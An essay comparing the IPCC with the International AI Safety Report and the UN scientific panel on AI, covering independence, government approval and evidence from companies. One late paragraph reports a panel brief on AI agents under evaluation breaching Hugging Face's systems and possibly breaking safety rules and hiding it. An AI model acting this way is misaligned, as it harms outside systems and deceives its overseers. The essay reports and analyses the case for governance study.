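| Scope | Governments agree on it | The Chair decides |
| Writers | A bureau chooses, largely from nominees | The Chair appoints them |
| Final wording | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | The Chair and the writing team |
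| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Any source the writers judge to be of high quality |
| Timing | The last cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 | About a year between full editions, with updates |

### Guston's three criteria

Guston's first criterion was that a boundary organization helps people create things that both scientists and politicians can use. The IPCC clearly does this with its methods for counting emissions, and the AI Safety Report has begun to do so. Its 2026 edition contains capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios to 2030 from the OECD. Researchers could test these and officials could plan with them, though officials have no obligation to use them.

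Both bodies involve people from each side, as the second criterion requires, but the IPCC brings them closer together. Its authors have to defend their sentences to diplomats, while the AI Safety Report's writers receive comments through a secretariat that the UK AI Security Institute shares with Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

Neither body fits the third criterion, accountability to both sides, well. Governments control the IPCC's scope, budget and summaries. Scientists can criticize it or refuse to work for it, but no scientific body can give it orders. Scientists control the text of the AI Safety Report, and its formal political ties are mostly to the British government, which commissioned it, helps run its secretariat and owns the copyright. Guston thought a body would stay between science and politics because each side could withdraw its support. The American withdrawal had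 no visible effect on the report's text, but a British withdrawal could leave it without a secretariat.

### Hybrid choices and who can challenge them

Miller's functions show more of what happens inside the AI Safety Report, beginning with its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought analysis would be most valuable there because the uncertainty is greatest, and they wanted to complement other efforts, including the new UN panel. This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on a value judgement. Somebody who cares most about people AI has already harmed could reasonably want the best-documented harms to come first. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the edition's forewords, said that for the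 Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and called fair access to computing power and data essential. At the IPCC, India could have pressed for the report's outline to include these subjects.

The edition does not rank risks numerically, but the space it gives them suggests priorities. The longest section in its chapter on risks, at eight pages, covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Eight pages may well be right for a danger that could be very severe, or may reflect how much there was to explain. But it is partly an ethical question how much attention a severe and uncertain harm deserves compared with a milder one that is already happening.

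Deciding what counts as enough evidence is a hybrid choice too. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. How alarming such a test result is depends on whether one wants proof of danger before acting or proof of safety. The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods for estimating such risks, and concluded that technical questions are "tightly coupled" to questions of governance, such as who builds and checks the models of risk.

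The reviewers and writers are best placed to expose these choices, and they do not all agree. Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a member of the writing group, have argued that AI is a normal technology. So some deconstruction probably happens before publication. But a critic cannot block a sentence until someone explains it, as a country worried about its rice paddies could in SBSTA. Hybridization also happens mostly within the writing team, so governments have less reason to feel bound by the result.

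Both bodies do boundary work by promising to stay neutral on policy, but the promise is hard to keep. The AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, yet it says in a summary heading that layering multiple approaches "offers more robust risk management", which a regulator could easily read as advice.

The bodies differ most in cross-domain orchestration. In 1998 SBSTA asked the IPCC for a special report on land use and forests, after governments had agreed on controversial rules for them in the Kyoto Protocol. Hughes cites research showing that the report supplied the scientific basis and methods for putting those rules into practice, although governments had made them for political and economic reasons. The AI Safety Report's organizers present it at AI summits, but it has no standing committee like SBSTA to judge its findings or come back with a more precise question.

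### Is it an "IPCC for AI"?

The phrase accurately describes the ambition and much of the method, since both bodies recruit international experts to synthesize research for governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but says that no established mechanism exists for forming a scientific consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, provide one. Bommasani, who was also a member of the 2026 edition's writing group, thought the report already took too much work to add consensus-building to its duties.

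The IPCC requires political as well as scientific agreement on its text, and the AI Safety Report has no equivalent requirement. Governments had to agree to the IPCC's text even in its early years, before the formal rule of line-by-line approval. The IPCC's first summary of climate science went through a three-day meeting in 1990 with delegates from only 35 countries, a group not much larger than the AI Safety Report's panel.

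The usual argument against copying the IPCC is that it is too slow for AI, but government approval is a fairly small part of the IPCC's delay. The approval session takes about a week, whereas the outline, drafts and reviews take years. AI can change a lot in that time. Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, an assessment that took two years to write would understate the length of such tasks by a factor of about nine when it appeared. By the end of 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Governments could approve a short summary of a yearly AI report, though they would have to accept that some findings would be out of date within months.

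Dependence on companies for evidence is a harder problem. The IPCC's authors work mainly from published research that other scientists can check. The AI Safety Report's writers often have to rely on developers for evidence about the developers' own products, including tests for biological risk and much of the evidence on cyberattacks. The report marks company sources with an asterisk, which warns readers but does not let them repeat the tests. The writers note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Line-by-line approval would do nothing about this, because delegates would be negotiating over results that neither they nor the writers could verify. A right to inspect the companies' data would help more, but the IPCC offers no model for that.

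## The UN scientific panel on AI: independence, government influence and the missing negotiating body

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) depends on companies for evidence, much as the AI Safety Report does. Unlike the AI Safety Report, it reports to a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets the rules for both the panel and the Dialogue.

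### Forty experts and a yearly meeting

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

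The panel synthesizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It publishes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and can add shorter thematic briefs. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the report at the Global Dialogue.

No government approves the text of the panel's annual report. An early draft of the resolution asked the panel to "present its findings to the Dialogue". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council of states should also review the report and add footnotes, which would have let governments record objections without deleting anything. The final resolution kept the presentation but did not include the council, so governments can give the co-chairs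 their views but cannot add them to the report.

Countries adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the UN, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. In the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

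### The preliminary report

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue met in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). At a UN briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The IPCC gives reviewers longer than that to comment on a single draft, so the panel's schedule left no room for outside review on the IPCC's scale.

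Much of the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concerns who controls AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside checks them. The UN panel concluded that, without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

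It is less clear how the members dealt with disagreement. They described the report as a "broad consensus" and said that no member was expected to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim, that the report was the minimum they all agreed on. Researchers at Umeå University objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had smoothed over differences when its mandate was to document them. Ressa's account supports their criticism, since she said that getting 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre. The panel could have recorded dissent in footnotes with little extra time.

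Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they received the report. The EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Several participants in a later discussion at the Brookings Institution thought the report had helped the UN look beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract.

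### Independent of whom?

Tony Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

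Both positions are principled, but they also match each side's interests. A country with leading universities and AI companies can influence the evidence without a formal channel, because its researchers produce so much of it. The panel found that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A country with few AI researchers may be able to exert influence only through its government. The panel's geographical balance helps, but a member serving in a personal capacity has no duty to raise a government's concerns.

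Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. One reason to include them is that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and holds much of the knowledge about them. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they could soften a finding when a panel works by consensus.

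Readers could judge the panel's independence more easily if they could see its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of interest in the report. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The researchers said these omissions were not evidence of capture, and noted that the IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, although a standing committee reviews them. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

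Governments also wanted distance from the UN bureaucracy. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN system. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. But the office has its own policy mandate, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two.

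The resolution did not settle how the panel should handle evidence, review or disagreement. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets such rules, but the UN panel has to write its own. At the February meeting, Britain urged the members to agree on procedures and publish them, but they do not appear to have done so. Without published procedures, nobody can tell whether the panel's independence comes from its rules or from the good intentions of its current members.

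In Guston's terms, governments are a principal with very few ways to intervene. They cannot change a sentence in the panel's reports, but donors can stop paying, and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027. The threat of either could make the panel cautious in general, but both measures are too broad to correct a particular mistake.

### Truth and preferences

At the July briefing Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, defended a clean separation between the panel and the Dialogue. He distinguished truth from preferences and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. This is a form of boundary work that Miller called purification. Bengio is right that governments can distort a text, as they did in Berlin, but the panel's own choices may still reflect preferences.

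The "evidence dilemma", which the panel describes much as the AI Safety Report does, is an example. How long policymakers should wait for evidence depends on how likely a harm is, which is a factual question, and on how much worse it would be to act too late than too early, which is a value judgement. A scientific panel can estimate the likelihood, but it has to make that value judgement too if it says the evidence is sufficient.

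Hybridization therefore does take place, but among the panel's 40 members, without officials in the bargaining. The report's reference to a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, is a small example. The panel wrote that financing from several kinds of donor, including this fund, "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treated the fund as the panel's proposed response to concentration. That overstates a tentative remark, but the panel should have expected people to read it as advice, since it named one fund in a discussion of remedies.

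*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected to the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The definition leaves out the people who design and train these systems, and Salvaggio thought its apparent neutrality was political because governments may copy the wording into policy. This is useful deconstruction because it identifies an assumption and implies a remedy. It is less convincing as a criticism of the whole report, which states elsewhere that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and the release of models.

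Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems without explaining how it chose its priorities. Similar doubts apply to the AI Safety Report's scope. The panel does not have to answer its critics, but it may do so in its 2027 report.

### Two reports and a shared chair

To reconcile independence with government involvement, researchers at Carnegie and Oxford proposed that different bodies produce two reports (Carnegie Endowment 2024). Experts would write one quickly and independently, and the UN would produce the other more slowly, with governments deeply involved. The two efforts could share advisers, experts or staff, but the researchers warned that too much entanglement could slow or compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

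Governments set up something rather different. The AI Safety Report serves as the fast expert report, but the UN panel also works fast and has full discretion over its text. There are now two expert reports, and nobody is writing one for governments to negotiate.

Bengio connects the AI Safety Report, which he chairs, and the UN panel, which he co-chairs. He probably helps them avoid duplication, and the AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to complement the panel. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that the overlap between the two reports had helped different forums converge on the same list of risks. But Resolution 79/325 does not mention the AI Safety Report, so the link could disappear when Bengio leaves either post. Because he holds both roles, agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. He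 has the last word on the AI Safety Report but less control at the UN, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa.

### What the Global Dialogue cannot do

When reporters asked why the panel made no recommendations, Ressa said those would come from the Dialogue in Geneva. But the resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices that meets for up to two days a year. It does not authorize the Dialogue to endorse the panel's findings, ask it for further work or adopt a common method of measurement.

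| | SBSTA | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Government delegates | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Expert advice | Delegates judge it and pass their judgement to the COP | Participants hear the panel's report and discuss it |
| Measurement rules | Delegates negotiate them | No mandate |
| Outcome | Conclusions that feed into binding decisions | A summary by the co-chairs |

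As a result, other bodies settle many of the hybrid choices about AI. Tanner and colleagues list several examples from the summer of 2026. A study group of the International Telecommunication Union was working on benchmarks, and European standards bodies had approved the first of a set of standards to support the EU's AI Act. New York and California were coordinating their definitions of an AI incident. The US government was setting up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Each of these choices combines facts and values. For example, whether a near miss counts as an incident depends on what the count is meant to warn about. Most governments have no part in the American decision and cannot see how officials make it. Other choices, such as how much risk is acceptable in a new model, are still left largely to the companies.

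The Dialogue could become more than a forum for discussion. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the first two meetings produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, which would be hybridization on a large scale. According to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the first meeting ended with only a summary, in which the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This is closer to what SBSTA does, though agreeing that evaluation is a priority is much easier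 than agreeing how to evaluate. The Dialogue also has no mandate to meet again after that.

A committee like SBSTA might achieve little for AI by itself. SBSTA's decisions about inventories matter because countries have promised in a treaty to report their emissions. No comparable global treaty requires governments to report on AI systems. That is partly why AI has no negotiating body, and it means governments could ignore whatever method a committee certified.

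The best argument for the present arrangement is that the UN Scientific Panel on AI can work faster and speak more candidly because its link to governments is weak. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel was most concerned that today's training can give agents goals of their own, and that agents may break safety rules they understand and then hide it. It added that its findings were not subject to UN review or approval. Line-by-line approval would have given the United States, which had opposed the panel, a chance to delay or weaken a text about a leading American company. But speed means less checking, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

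This is a good reason to keep governments out of the panel's drafting, but SBSTA does not draft the IPCC's reports either. In principle, governments could leave the panel alone and set up a separate committee to decide what to do with its findings. But such a committee would make the findings more consequential. Governments fought over the income groups in Berlin because a climate agreement was coming, and the AI panel may be free to speak partly because nothing binding follows from what it writes. If its findings started to determine which models companies could release, governments and companies would have much more reason to pressure its members.

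### Limiting AI by perplexity

A hypothetical case shows what such a committee might have to decide. Suppose a leading AI company proposed that developers agree on limits to their systems' capabilities, measured by perplexity (how well a model predicts text), and that each developer show adequate safeguards before passing a limit.

A model predicts text by giving a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word. If it gave the two words of a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that no model may go below until its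 developer has shown adequate safeguards.

Anyone with the model and the text can calculate the number, but a limit based on it is a hybrid because someone has to choose the text, decide how low a score is too dangerous, and judge which safeguards are adequate. The choice of text affects the score, since a model that predicts computer code very well may be worse at predicting a conversation in Swahili. That choice also involves a political judgment, though it looks more technical than the other two, because choosing code would imply a view about which abilities to worry about.

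A rival company might object that a model can get better at completing tasks without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, for example, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can have this effect. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became more powerful.

The rival would be deconstructing the proposal by exposing its assumption that a model's skill at prediction reflects its abilities. The objection would be reasonable, but both companies would have a commercial interest in how the question was settled, since a limit on one measure would favour whichever developer relied least on it. The UN panel could help with the factual question by reviewing the evidence on how closely perplexity reflects what models can do. But its mandate does not allow it to recommend a limit, and the Dialogue, which meets only once a year, could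 only discuss one. The companies could agree on a measure between meetings, and governments would then be arguing about whether to replace a standard already in use.
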